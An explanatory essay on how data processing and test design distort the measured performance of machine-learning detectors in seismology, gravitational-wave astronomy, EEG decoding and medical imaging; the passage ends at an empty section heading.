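Researchers still report results on balanced sets of windows. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (Abdullin, Anikiev and bin Waheed, 2025) tested a version of PhaseNet, a widely used phase picker, on 9,000 windows of 30 seconds. With an added check on which sensor components had influenced the score, 99% of its detections were correct and it found 97% of the events. If half the windows contained an event, these figures imply that it flagged about 1% of the noise windows. A day contains 2,880 such windows, so the detector would raise nearly 30 false alarms daily if everyday noise resembled the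 noise in the test.

### Two months of recordings from Groningen

In *Deep learning for low-magnitude earthquake detection on a multi-level sensor network* (2021), Shaheen, bin Waheed and colleagues tested a detector on both fixed windows and a continuous stream. Gas extraction causes small earthquakes in Groningen, in the Netherlands, where the stations have sensors at four depths. Earthquake waves reach the deepest sensor first, while surface noise reaches the shallowest first.

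The researchers were concerned that the network would learn to expect the arrival at a particular point in the 30-second window, so they cut each window 17 times, with the arrival in a different place each time. They did the same for the noise. This turned 3,991 windows into 67,847.

The network classified every test window correctly, but the researchers appear to have split the data into training and test sets after making the shifted copies. If they split it at random, with 60% going to training, practically every test window had a shifted copy of itself in the training set, and the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the network would classify new recordings.

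Running the detector on a continuous stream was a harder test. In two months of recordings from five stations, it examined a new window every ten seconds, or more than 500,000 per station. It reported an earthquake only if at least two stations flagged the same window. Of its 45 detections, 5 were false and 40 were real earthquakes, half of which were missing from the catalogue. STA/LTA, with a threshold low enough to find 39 real earthquakes, produced 917 false detections.

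Requiring at least two stations to agree greatly reduces false alarms. If each of five stations wrongly flags 0.1% of its windows, independently of the others, the chance that at least two wrongly flag the same window is about 10 × 0.001², or one in 100,000. With one window per second, false alarms fall from 86 a day at each station to fewer than one a day for the whole group. Real stations are not fully independent, since a storm can shake several at once.

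All five false detections in Groningen came from windows that exactly two stations had flagged. Requiring three stations to flag a window would have removed all five, along with seven of the 40 real earthquakes.

### The same waveform with different scores

Shifting the training windows makes a network less dependent on one position, but it may still give different answers at different positions. Park, Beroza and Ellsworth (2022) reported in *Caution* that small changes in the input could substantially change the output of neural phase pickers. The same picker could produce different picks from the same recording, depending on how the user had preprocessed it or where the windows began. STA/LTA doesn't have this problem. The researchers used the early stages of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquake sequence in California to show how this inconsistency affects the completeness and reliability of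 earthquake catalogues. As remedies, they suggested combining several models or accepting only picks that receive enough votes.

In *Making Phase-Picking Neural Networks More Consistent and Interpretable*, Park, Delbridge and Shelly (2024) looked for remedies in the network itself and in its training. Existing pickers' scores did not reliably rise with the signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how clearly a wave stands out from the background. A user who raised the score threshold could therefore lose clear arrivals and keep false ones.

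One likely cause is the way these networks shrink the recording. PhaseNet does this in four stages, each of which keeps one value in four, so 256 samples, or 2.56 seconds of recording, become a single position. Moving the window by one sample changes which values the network keeps. This is aliasing, which also occurs when an image is resized without smoothing. The remedy in both cases is an antialiasing filter. In these networks, it averages neighbouring values before any are discarded, so a brief spike is less likely to vanish when the window moves.

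Scaling can also make the input depend on the window. Many programs, including Ross and colleagues', divide each window by its largest amplitude. If a P wave has an amplitude of 1 and the S wave after it has an amplitude of 5, the P wave is scaled to 1 in windows that end before the S wave arrives and to 0.2 once the window reaches the S wave. An antialiasing filter inside the network can't prevent this, but training on shifted windows can teach the network to handle it.

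Park and colleagues combined an antialiasing filter with a new way of arranging the training data. Networks adjust their parameters after each small group of training examples, called a batch. The researchers filled a batch with successively shifted versions of a single waveform, so that each adjustment accounted for many positions at once. They applied both changes to a widely used picker and tested it on Ridgecrest recordings from 4 to 16 July 2019. The shifted batches made the scores significantly more consistent. With the filter added, the scores could also rise with the signal-to-noise ratio, which makes the threshold a more useful control. The test covered one network design and one earthquake sequence.

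Another option is to average predictions over several window positions in deployment. *Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking* (2025) tried this on two pickers, PhaseNet and PickNet, with 13 shifts of up to 1.5 seconds in either direction. The averaging changed the timing errors very little, probably because the networks had already trained on shifted windows. This result doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because every window in the experiment contained a known arrival. The experiment therefore measured how accurately the networks timed arrivals, not how often they made false detections.

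Disagreement between versions of the same recording was a more useful warning of error. The researchers compared PickNet's direct pick with picks averaged over shifted, filtered and rotated versions. When they kept only the three quarters of picks on which these versions roughly agreed, the share of direct picks within half a second of the analyst's rose from 49% to 63%.

### Whether there was an arrival, and when

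Even a consistent score can be hard to interpret. Most pickers output a score for every moment in the window. They are trained to reproduce a smooth bump centred on the analyst's pick, and users treat the height of the highest peak as the probability that the pick is right. *Divide and conquer* (Park, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) showed that this height is neither the probability that an arrival exists nor the probability that its time is correct, because training forces the output to take the shape of the bump.

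A low peak in a network's output can reflect uncertainty about when an earthquake signal arrives or about whether there is one at all. Suppose a recording certainly contains an arrival, but it is equally likely to be at either of two well-separated times. A network that has learned the average target outputs two peaks of height 0.5. If a second recording has only one possible arrival time but an even chance of being just noise, the network outputs one peak of height 0.5. A detection threshold of 0.6 rejects both recordings, although the first certainly contains an earthquake.

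Park and colleagues therefore use two models. The first gives a calibrated score for whether the window contains an arrival, so about 80% of windows with a score of 0.8 should contain one. The second assigns a probability to each possible arrival time. A monitoring service can then keep a high-scoring detection with an uncertain arrival time and ask an analyst to look at it. The calibration can still fail on a stream if arrivals are much rarer there than in the calibration data.

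*An Explainable Phase-picking Model That Imitates Human Workflow* adds a conventional trigger in front of the two networks. The trigger removes much of the quiet noise before it reaches the detector network, which should bring the balance of classes closer to that of ordinary training data. However, the remaining noise is harder to classify because all of it set off the trigger.

The timing model's probabilities can also indicate which picks are difficult. Park, Stevens and Delbridge (2026), in *Predictive Distributions as a Data-Driven Indicator for Phase-Pick Confidence*, found that the model spread them over a wider range of times for harder picks, even though every training label gave the catalogue's time a probability of one, whatever the pick's quality.

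### Gravitational waves: error rates that do not carry over

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO observatories at Hanford and Livingston, in the United States, record them as small changes in length. The standard search method, matched filtering, compares the recordings with many simulated signals, called templates. It is slow, and it must distinguish real signals from glitches, short disturbances that can occur several times a minute and sometimes resemble a merger.

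Neural networks are much faster than the standard search, and early ones seemed to match it on one-second windows. Gebhard, Kilbertus and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional neural networks*, argued that such results don't show how a network would perform on a continuous stream of data.

Part of their argument concerns class balance. Training works best when about half the windows contain a signal, but real signals are extremely rare. The network's output depends on the proportions in its training data, so error rates measured on a similar mixture apply only to that mixture. How well a template matches a recording doesn't depend on the number of signals in a training set.

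Overlapping windows cause another problem. Neighbouring windows share data, so a single glitch may cause false positives in several of them. Multiplying the false-positive rate by the number of windows per hour therefore does not give the number of separate false alarms per hour. Some windows also contain only part of a signal, which leaves their correct label unclear. Someone also has to decide how to count consecutive outputs, which is not necessary in a test on separate windows. For example, the outputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 around one merger could count as one detection or as one detection and several false alarms.

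The signal's position in the window matters here too. George and Huerta had trained an earlier network on one-second windows in which the signal always peaked in the last quarter. Gebhard and colleagues pointed out that a network whose final layers treat each position separately can learn to look for strong, fast oscillations in that region and ignore the rest of the signal.

Their most basic objection is that a false-positive rate describes a whole test set, so it gives every candidate the same level of confidence, whether the signal is faint or unmistakable. To announce a discovery, astronomers need to know how often noise alone would produce a candidate at least as strong as the one they found.

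The standard gravitational-wave search measures its false-alarm rate directly. It shifts one observatory's recording in time by more than a gravitational wave needs to travel between the two sites, then searches again. No real signal can appear in both recordings at compatible times after the shift, so any coincidence must come from noise. The search counts the coincidences at least as strong as a candidate to get that candidate's false-alarm rate. This test uses the observatories' own noise, including glitches, and signals are as rare in it as they are in actual observation.

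### A network that marks times instead of windows

Gebhard and colleagues built a network that avoids some of these problems. It outputs a score for each moment instead of one label per window. Each score depends on two seconds of recording from both observatories. All the network's layers apply the same calculation at every position, so it can't learn where in a training example the signal usually lies.

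The researchers added simulated black-hole mergers to real LIGO noise. A program smoothed the network's scores, applied a threshold, and took the middle of each stretch above it as a candidate time. A candidate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 seconds of the true time. Every other candidate counted as a false alarm, including a second candidate for the same merger. Scoring candidates this way makes the result easy to apply to a continuous stream of data.

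The network found 89% of the simulated mergers and raised a false alarm every 19.5 minutes on average. It also found all ten real black-hole mergers from LIGO's first two observing runs. It missed only a merger of two neutron stars, a kind of event that was not in its training data.

A false alarm every 19.5 minutes means about 74 a day, close to the 86 in the calculation above. The two observing runs produced only eleven confirmed mergers in total, so nearly all the network's candidates would be false. Gebhard and colleagues therefore recommend using such networks to quickly mark times for slower methods to examine, not to claim discoveries. A higher threshold or stronger smoothing of the scores reduces false alarms but makes the network miss more signals.

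They also tested what the network responded to by starting with pure noise and adjusting it until the network's output indicated a signal. If the network had learned to respond only to gravitational waves, the adjustments should have looked like gravitational waves. Some did, with oscillations that grew faster and stronger, but others looked nothing like them. The researchers could still produce a detection while keeping the recording at zero for a quarter of a second around the time of the supposed merger. Natural noise is unlikely to contain such patterns, so the experiment doesn't show how often false alarms would occur. But it shows that the network can detect a merger with high confidence when the most distinctive part of the signal is missing.

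## Filters that move information in time in brain recordings

Neuroscientists often know what a volunteer saw or did, and use a classifier to find out when the brain held that information. Filtering the recordings beforehand can make the information appear earlier or later than the brain actually held it.

Researchers use time-resolved decoding to find when brain activity differs between conditions. Suppose a volunteer looks at hundreds of pictures, half of faces and half of cars, while electrodes record EEG. Researchers cut the recording into trials, each aligned to the moment a picture appeared. They train one classifier on the voltages 100 milliseconds after that moment, another on the voltages a few milliseconds later, and so on, and test each on trials that were not used to train it. If the classifier for 170 milliseconds is right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, they conclude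 that brain activity at 170 milliseconds differed between faces and cars. The method also works with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field.

The conclusion is sound only if the value stored for 170 milliseconds depends solely on what the electrodes recorded at that moment. After filtering, it usually depends on earlier and later moments too.

### Why researchers remove slow drift

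The skin produces slow voltages that can drift by hundreds of microvolts within a few minutes, according to *Filtering Out Low-Frequency Drifts from the EEG*, a LibreTexts textbook exercise by Steven Luck. This drift gives every trial a different starting level. Because the brain's response to a picture is typically a few microvolts, the drift can hide the difference between responses to faces and cars.

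A high-pass filter weakens everything slower than a chosen cutoff. Luck recommends a cutoff of 0.1 hertz for most studies, which targets changes that take longer than about ten seconds to rise and fall. Many researchers also apply baseline correction, which takes the average voltage in a short interval before the picture and subtracts it from the whole trial.

### A response that appears before it begins

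A simple high-pass filter subtracts from each sample the average of the samples around it. Suppose the brain's response has a value of 1 for three samples and 0 at all other times, and the filter averages the current sample, the two before it and the two after it. One sample before the response begins, the recorded value is 0, but the average is 0.4 because it includes the first two samples of the response. The filter therefore outputs 0 − 0.4 = −0.4.

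The table also shows what happens if researchers then apply baseline correction, using the two samples before the response as the baseline. The last column shows a filter that averages only the current sample and the four before it:

| Samples from onset | Original | Centred filter | Centred filter, then baseline correction | Filter using only past and present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
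| −2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the brain responds to faces with 1 and to cars with −1, so that the values for cars are those in the table with every sign reversed. With the centred filter, the two conditions differ by 0.8 both during the response and one sample before it. If the noise is the same at both moments, a classifier is as accurate just before the response begins as it is during the response.

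Using the same filter for both conditions doesn't prevent this problem, whereas saving real and generated images in the same format does remove a compression cue. The filter left opposite artifacts in the two conditions because the brain responses were opposite. Testing on held-out trials doesn't reveal the problem because those trials were filtered too.

The change of sign also causes a problem when researchers train a classifier at one moment and test it at another to see whether the brain keeps information in the same form. In the example, a classifier trained during the response learns that positive values mean "face". Faces have negative values one sample earlier, so the classifier is consistently wrong when tested there. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* suggests that such filter effects may largely explain why many studies find accuracy below chance in these tests.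 Researchers unaware of these effects could easily conclude that the brain had reversed its code.

A lower cutoff corresponds to a longer average. When the average covers 51 samples instead of five, the three-sample response shifts earlier values by at most 0.06, but the distortion starts 25 samples before onset. But if the response lasts 30 samples, the value just before onset is −0.49. Lowering the cutoff therefore protects brief responses much better than sustained ones.

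### Emotional faces in the first tenth of a second

*Systematic biases in early ERP and ERF components* (Acunzo, MacKenzie and van Rossum, 2012) demonstrated the effect in real recordings. The study used event-related potentials, which are averages of the voltage over many trials of the same kind, rather than classifiers. Twenty-four volunteers saw happy, fearful and neutral faces and pressed a button when a happy face appeared at a cued location. Between 400 and 500 milliseconds after the face appeared, the voltage was much more positive for the happy faces that the volunteers had to respond to.

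The researchers then looked at the interval from 50 to 100 milliseconds, when visual information has only just reached the cortex. The difference between expressions was not significant without a high-pass filter or with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.1 hertz, but it was significant with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 hertz (p < 0.001). Anyone who saw only the data filtered at the two higher cutoffs could have reported that the brain distinguishes facial expressions within a tenth of a second.

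The 1-hertz filter had spread part of the late response backwards in time. The more a volunteer's late response differed between happy and neutral faces, the more the filter changed that volunteer's early difference, with a correlation of 0.95. The early effect disappeared when Acunzo and colleagues used a causal filter, which uses only past and present samples.

Late responses to fearful and neutral faces did not differ significantly on average, but the difference in each volunteer still predicted how the filter changed the early response (correlation 0.71). A late interval with no significant average effect can therefore distort an earlier one.

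High cutoffs were common at the time. Of 185 papers that Acunzo and colleagues checked in five journals, 80 used a cutoff above 0.1 hertz and 40 used 1 hertz or more. Six of ten studies of very early responses to facial expressions used a cutoff above 0.5 hertz. Their findings may still hold, because the size of the bias depends on the filter and the shape of the response. Acunzo and colleagues recommend a cutoff of 0.01 hertz by default and 0.1 hertz at most. When a study needs a higher cutoff, they recommend comparing the results with those from a lower one.

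Low-pass filters, which remove fast changes, also spread a response both backward and forward in time. In a simulation on a teaching page from the Paris Brain Institute (ICM), a 30-hertz low-pass filter made a process that never started before 150 milliseconds seem to start at 100 milliseconds.

### False decoding during a memory delay

Van Driel, Olivers and Fahrenfort (2021), in *High-pass filtering artifacts in multivariate classification of neural time series data*, tested whether filters also make classifiers produce misleading results. They used real EEG from a working memory experiment, in which volunteers kept something in mind during a delay, and simulated EEG, in which they knew exactly when the signal was present.

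In both, filtering produced above-chance decoding in periods without the corresponding brain activity. A cutoff as low as 0.05 hertz, half of what Luck recommends, could cause this. The 2019 preprint by van Driel and colleagues had given 0.1 hertz as the lowest cutoff with false decoding. It also explained that memory experiments are especially vulnerable because their trials are long and the signal of interest may itself change slowly, so the filter treats part of it as drift. Acunzo and colleagues' finding that 0.1 hertz was harmless for a brief response to a face therefore doesn't apply to a memory that lasts for seconds.

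Baseline correction made matters worse, and the table shows how this can happen. In face trials, the centred filter gives the two baseline samples an average of −0.3, so baseline correction adds 0.3 to the whole trial. The average difference between faces and cars in the baseline disappears, which makes the data look clean. But long after the response has ended, faces have a value of 0.3 and cars −0.3, so a classifier can tell them apart for the rest of the trial.

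As an alternative, van Driel and colleagues adapted robust detrending, which fits a smooth curve to the recording, giving little weight to outlying samples, and subtracts it. Ordinary robust detrending also displaced information, because the curve bends towards a long brain response as if it were drift. The adapted version masks every period in which the experiment should evoke a brain response, fits the curve to the rest, and subtracts it from the whole recording. In the simplest case, the curve is a flat line. Fitting it to all eleven original values in the table puts the line at 3/11, or 0.27, and subtracting it changes the values before the response from 0 to −0.27. With the three response samples masked, the line is at 0, so subtracting it changes nothing.

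Masked detrending caused no displacement in either the real or the simulated data. It requires researchers to know in advance when responses may occur, and a response outside the mask could still bend the fitted curve. For clean recordings with strong signals, van Driel and colleagues conclude that skipping both filtering and detrending may work adequately.

Not every decoding result obtained with a 0.1-hertz filter is false. *A Hierarchy of Functional States in Working Memory* originally used a cutoff of 0.1 hertz. After learning of the problem, the researchers repeated all their analyses with a cutoff of 0.01 hertz and got nearly identical results.

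### Should filtering replace baseline correction?

Specialists agree that these artifacts exist but disagree about how to avoid them. Tanner, Morgan-Short and Luck began the dispute with *How inappropriate high-pass filters can produce artifactual effects and incorrect conclusions* (2015). They recorded brain responses to errors of grammar and meaning, and found that high-pass filters with cutoffs of 0.3 hertz and above created false effects that came before the real ones and had the opposite sign, as in the numerical example. They recommended keeping baseline correction.

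In *High-pass filters and baseline correction in M/EEG analysis*, Maess, Schröger and Widmann (2016) agreed that the distortions were real and that slow signals can carry important information. But they objected that the test recordings contained very little slow noise, so filtering them could show little benefit. They also argued that filtering should replace baseline correction in certain applications. In *On high-pass filter artifacts (they're real) and baseline correction*, Tanner, Norton and colleagues (2016) replied that baseline correction is a good idea.

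Baseline correction subtracts a single number from each trial, so it can't change the shape of a response or move it earlier in time. But it can't remove drift that continues during the trial, and it passes any noise in the baseline on to every later sample. A high-pass filter removes continuing drift and doesn't depend on a short baseline interval, but it spreads the response in time.

In *How much baseline correction do we need in ERP research?*, Alday (2019) argues that traditional baseline correction is statistically unnecessary. The correction assumes that the conditions don't differ systematically before the stimulus. If they don't, subtracting the baseline can't reveal a difference between them and may add noise. Alday proposes including the baseline as a variable in the statistical model, so that the data determine how much of it to remove.

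The results of van Driel and colleagues are a reason not to combine filtering and baseline correction in decoding without checking, because the correction can hide evidence that the filter has moved information in time.

### What 2,592 pipelines had in common

Researchers who choose preprocessing by the accuracy it produces may favour the steps that cause these errors. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* provides evidence from seven decoding problems, with recordings from 40 volunteers. The study covers every combination of the options for eight preprocessing steps, a total of 2,592 pipelines. It tests each pipeline with EEGNet, a neural network that receives the whole trial, and with a simple classifier at each time point.

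Stronger high-pass filtering generally raised decoding performance. With the time-point classifiers, a cutoff of 0.5 hertz did significantly better than 0.1 hertz in five of seven problems. With EEGNet, the 0.5-hertz cutoff did best overall, but its advantage over 0.1 hertz was not significant in any of the seven problems.

For the time-point classifiers, the main score summed the statistical evidence over all moments with significant decoding. A filter that spreads the same information over more moments can raise this score without making any one classifier more accurate. This may explain part of the advantage of stronger filtering, since peak accuracy was similar in most pipelines. But stronger filtering also removes noise, which is a legitimate reason for a better score.

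Before the stimulus, the brain can't know which picture will appear, so decoding the condition above chance in that period indicates an error. Many pipelines did this, especially the higher-scoring ones. It was more likely when the pipeline subtracted a straight-line trend from each trial, filtered out everything above 6 hertz, or omitted baseline correction, and in some problems when it used the 0.5-hertz high-pass filter. The researchers suggest a centred filter as one likely cause and recommend always decoding the baseline as a check. This check is more informative without baseline correction, which can hide the false effect.

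Filter cutoffs are not always comparable between studies. In the software used for this comparison, a "0.1 hertz" filter halves the amplitude at 0.05 hertz, whereas Luck's 0.1-hertz filter halves it at 0.1 hertz.

### Eyes and muscles that give away the answer

Removing eye and muscle artifacts lowered decoding performance. The software split each recording into components with separate sources and discarded those that looked like eye movements or muscle activity. With the time-point classifiers, removing muscle artifacts had a significant effect in all seven problems, and removing eye artifacts in six.

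With EEGNet, eye artifacts mattered significantly in only one problem, in which volunteers searched for a target on the left or right of a screen. People tend to glance towards a target, and the voltage from their eyes then shows which side it is on. Removing muscle artifacts had its greatest effect when the task was to decode which hand a volunteer had used to press a button. The muscles of the two hands and arms produce different signals, so a classifier can identify the hand without using brain activity.

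The researchers conclude that such artifacts probably raised accuracy, but the removal method can also discard brain signals, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing those signals from the effect of losing the artifacts. Artifacts unrelated to the label should act as noise, so removing them should help. Winkler, Debener and colleagues (2015), in *On the influence of high-pass filtering*, found that accuracy rose when software removed artifact components from the recordings of 21 people who listened for unusual sounds.

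Zhang and Luck (2025), in *Assessing the impact of artifact correction and artifact rejection*, tested other kinds of classifier on a wide range of tasks. Correcting artifacts and discarding bad trials rarely improved decoding. They still advise correction, because artifacts that differ between conditions can inflate accuracy. All their data came from healthy adults in laboratories with high-quality equipment, so the results may be different for infants, patients or people who are moving around.

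Information can also move across the scalp. EEG voltages are differences from a reference, and subtracting one electrode from all the others copies its signal into every channel. When decoding whether a volunteer had made an error, EEGNet did better with an electrode at the top of the head as the reference than with the average of all electrodes. That electrode is close to where the brain's response to errors is strongest. The copied signal may help the classifier, but copying makes it harder to tell where on the scalp the information came from.

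The most accurate pipeline can therefore be the least valid one if the aim is to learn when or where the brain processes something. Eye movements, hand muscle activity and responses displaced in time by a filter all help to predict the label, but they don't show when or where that processing happens. Eye signals may still be useful in a device that only has to recognize what its user wants. They would become a shortcut if the developers trained the device on healthy volunteers and then gave it to patients who cannot move their eyes.

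### Filters that need the future

A brain-computer interface translates brain signals into commands as the user produces them, for example to select letters or steer a wheelchair. A centred filter can't run live because it needs samples that have not been recorded yet. Acunzo and colleagues explain that researchers apply such filters to stored data, often by running a causal filter over the recording forwards and then backwards.

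In the comparison of pipelines, the 0.5-hertz filter spanned 6.6 seconds and the 0.1-hertz filter 33 seconds, while a trial lasted 1.2 seconds. Half of each span covers data recorded after the moment being filtered, so an interface would have to wait 3.3 or 16.5 seconds to process that moment in the same way.

Filters this long also mix neighbouring trials, which could carry information from test trials into training trials. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* tests this for the distinction between faces and cars. The researchers divided each recording into five segments and filtered them separately, so that nothing could pass between training and test data. Accuracy was no higher when they filtered the whole recording at once. This kind of leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy in that experiment, but the test doesn't rule out false timing within a trial.

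Training a classifier on data from a centred filter and then deploying it with a causal one creates a mismatch. In the numerical example, the response of 1, 1, 1 becomes 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 in training but 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 in deployment, followed by a longer negative tail. Training with the causal filter avoids this, although the classifier may then score lower on stored data. Another option is to leave out the slow filter. EEGNet scored well above the average of all 2,592 pipelines on recordings with no preprocessing except its own rescaling, though some of that advantage may have come from eye and muscle signals left in the data.

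## Resizing and hidden processing in medical images

Doctors estimate the age of a fetus partly from the circumference of its head, which they measure on an ultrasound image. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (Gao, Hart and Sullivan, 2026) tested whether a network trained on images from hospital machines could take this measurement with a $1,350 handheld probe. When software squashed the handheld images to fit the network, the average error was 49.45 millimetres, on heads averaging 312 millimetres around. The error fell to 16.59 millimetres when the software kept the images' proportions and padded the edges.

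### A head squashed to fit the network

The network classifies each pixel as head or background, then a program fits an ellipse to the head's outline and calculates its circumference. Gao and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different random starting points on about 800 images from HC18, a public dataset from a Dutch hospital. On 200 other HC18 images, the average error was 2.34 millimetres.

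The network takes images 768 pixels wide and 512 tall, but the handheld images are 987 wide and 1,424 tall. Direct resizing multiplies widths by 768/987, or 0.78, and heights by 512/1,424, or 0.36. A round object 600 pixels across becomes 467 pixels wide and 216 tall. Padding, also called letterboxing, multiplies both dimensions by 0.36 and fills the rest of the frame with black, so the same object stays round, at 216 pixels across.

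Gao and colleagues also tried a method with two passes. The network first finds the head in a padded image, then receives a close-up in the right proportions. The table gives the average error on 18 patients, and the standard deviation of that error across the five copies of the network:

| Preparation of the handheld images | Average error (mm) | Spread between networks (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Squashed | 49.45 | 12.03 |
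| Padded | 16.59 | 0.57 |
| Two passes | 16.12 | 0.62 |

The networks must have marked the wrong pixels in the squashed images, and their measurements were too small for every patient. Squashing did not by itself make the ellipse too small, because the program stretched the network's output back to the original proportions before fitting the ellipse. A network that marked the squashed head perfectly would have given the right answer. A loss of detail can't explain the larger error either, because squashed images give the network more pixels across the width of the head than padded ones do.

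The training images included flipped, rotated, enlarged and shrunken heads, but apparently none stretched along one axis. This probably also explains why the five networks disagreed about flattened heads. They had all learned from the same normally shaped heads and agreed closely about such heads, but nothing in training determined what they should do with a flattened one. Disagreement between retrained copies could therefore be a sign of a mismatch, and checking for it doesn't require the correct answers.

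Tests on HC18 could not have revealed the problem. After cropping, its images already have the same proportions as the network's input, so squashing and padding produce identical inputs.

### The error that remains

With the best preparation, the error was still about seven times as large as on HC18. Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the loss to squashing, but their figures imply a larger share. The error rose by 47.11 millimetres between HC18 and the squashed images, and the two-pass method removed 33.33 millimetres of that increase, or 71%.

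Some of the remaining error comes from the reference measurement, which the sonographer took on a hospital machine the same day. When the researchers instead compared the network with a hand-drawn outline of the handheld image, its error fell from 16.12 to 10.48 millimetres. For ten patients, the sonographer also measured the head on the handheld image. Those measurements differed from the hospital's by 14.38 millimetres on average, slightly more than the network's did.

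The network also placed the edge of the skull further in than the sonographer did. On the same ten images, its measurements were always smaller, by 8.12 millimetres on average. Adding a constant, estimated from the other patients, reduced the disagreement to 3.49 millimetres but worsened agreement with the hospital's measurements. Further training on up to 27 handheld images did not significantly improve the results.

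These figures come from a small group of patients at one clinic. The researchers excluded ten other patients because the hospital's measurement didn't match the image. The person who drew the outlines could also see the hospital's measurement, which may have influenced the outlines.

### How MRI measurements become public images

Squashing made a network perform worse than it could, but hidden processing has also made algorithms look better than they are. *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The algorithms tested reconstruct images instead of classifying them, but processing the training and test data in the same way can inflate a classifier's scores too.

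An MRI scanner measures k-space, a grid of numbers that describe how strongly different wave patterns contribute to the image. Numbers near the centre describe broad patterns, and those near the edge describe fine detail. The inverse Fourier transform adds the patterns together to produce the image's pixels. Measuring the whole grid takes a long time, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from part of it. At an acceleration factor of 4, the scanner measures a quarter of the points.

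To test such an algorithm, researchers usually take a complete k-space, delete most of it, reconstruct the picture from the rest, and compare the result with the picture from the complete data. This requires raw measurements, which hospitals rarely keep, according to *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). Finished images are much easier to find, so many researchers download those, convert them back into k-space with a Fourier transform, and treat the result as if a scanner had measured it.

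But the scanner's software has already processed those images. It often surrounds the measured k-space data with zeros before making the image. This zero-padding is a form of interpolation that adds pixels but no detail. The software also combines the signals from several receiver coils into one brightness value per pixel. A database may then compress the image as a JPEG.

### Why the processed data are easier to reconstruct

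Zero-padding surrounds the real measurements with zeros, so they fill only the centre of a larger grid. Most undersampling patterns keep more points near the centre than at the edges, so they keep a larger share of the real measurements than the reported acceleration factor suggests.

Suppose the scanner measured 200 by 200 points and the software padded the grid to 400 by 400. A researcher who keeps 17% of the 160,000 points reports an acceleration factor of 6. Shimron and colleagues found that if the sampling plan strongly favours the centre, the kept points include 38% of the real measurements, or 15,200 of 40,000, so the true acceleration factor is only 2.6. The true factor is 4.1 if the plan favours the centre less strongly, and 6 if it spreads the points evenly.

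The padding isn't obvious when someone converts the image back to k-space, because combining the coils fills the empty part with small artificial values that make the grid look fully measured.

JPEG compression helps in another way, by removing many of the fine patterns from an image. Many reconstruction algorithms fill in missing measurements by looking for an image with a compact description, which is easier to find when there are fewer fine patterns.

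Shimron and colleagues measured both effects by adding the processing themselves to raw knee scans from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI measurements. They tested compressed sensing, which looks for an image with a compact description; dictionary learning, which builds the image from a small set of reusable patches; and a neural network called MoDL. For each version of the data, they tuned and tested the algorithms separately, using 1,427 images from 80 people for training and 122 images from seven others for testing. The table shows how processing changed the average error, compared with the same data without that processing:

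| Algorithm | Double padding, centre mildly favoured | Double padding, centre strongly favoured | JPEG quality 20, acceleration 2 | JPEG quality 20, acceleration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | −26% | −34% | −67% | −39% |
| Dictionary learning | −37% | −42% | −36% | −15% |
| Neural network | −38% | −41% | −44% | −36% |

The error fell steadily as the researchers added more padding or stronger compression. Their abstract gives the largest artificial improvement as 48%, but their compressed sensing results reach 67%. Even JPEG compression at the default quality of 75, which left reconstructions looking about the same, lowered the neural network's error by 30% in one example.

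With stronger compression, the reconstructed images looked worse, but their measured error fell. The researchers measured error against reference images that they had also compressed, so detail missing from both did not count as error.

These figures do not include another advantage, which comes from the absence of phase. Raw MRI data record the phase of the signal, which describes the position of each wave, but all the images in the experiment, including those without padding or compression, contained only brightness values. Without phase, one half of k-space mirrors the other, so an algorithm needs only about half the measurements to recover the full image.

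Comparing algorithms on the same processed data can still mislead, because processing can change which algorithm has the lower error. In Shimron and colleagues' results at an acceleration factor of 2, the neural network had a lower error than compressed sensing on uncompressed images (0.0064 against 0.0091), but a higher one after JPEG compression (0.0036 against 0.0030). They also point out that researchers compare acceleration factors between papers, so someone who uses raw data may look uncompetitive.

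### Telling the false gain from the real loss

Algorithms developed on processed images will eventually receive raw measurements from a scanner. When Shimron and colleagues gave unpadded data to a network trained on padded data, its performance dropped by 47%. The images were blurrier, and some details of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee that often tears, were barely visible.

Training on the wrong data accounts for only part of the drop. Unpadded data are harder to reconstruct even for a network trained on them, as the 38% and 41% differences in the table show. Much of the 47% may therefore be the loss of an advantage that the network should never have had. The harm from the mismatch is the difference in performance between this network and one trained on unpadded data when both reconstruct unpadded data. Training on unpadded data could remove only that part of the drop.

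### Measurements that the scanner never made

Even data that look raw can contain hidden processing. To save time, clinical scanners often skip part of k-space and calculate the missing values from differences between the receiver coils, a technique called parallel imaging. Some public datasets contain these calculated values and present the k-space as complete. Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes*, worked out the effect of testing a linear reconstruction method on such data.

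Let M be the points the scanner measured, K the points the researchers keep for their test, and F the full grid. W(A, B) stands for the weights that calculate the values at points B from those at points A. The reported error then depends on

W(M, K) W(K, F) − W(M, F).

The first term reconstructs the grid from the points in the test. The second term produced the reference directly from the scanner's measurements. If the researchers happen to keep exactly the points the scanner measured, the two terms are equal and the reported error is essentially zero, however inaccurate the calculated values are.

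In a simulation with a small artificial object, the reported error was slightly too low when the scanner had measured only half the points. The analysis doesn't yet cover neural networks, which are not linear.

### Whether practice has changed

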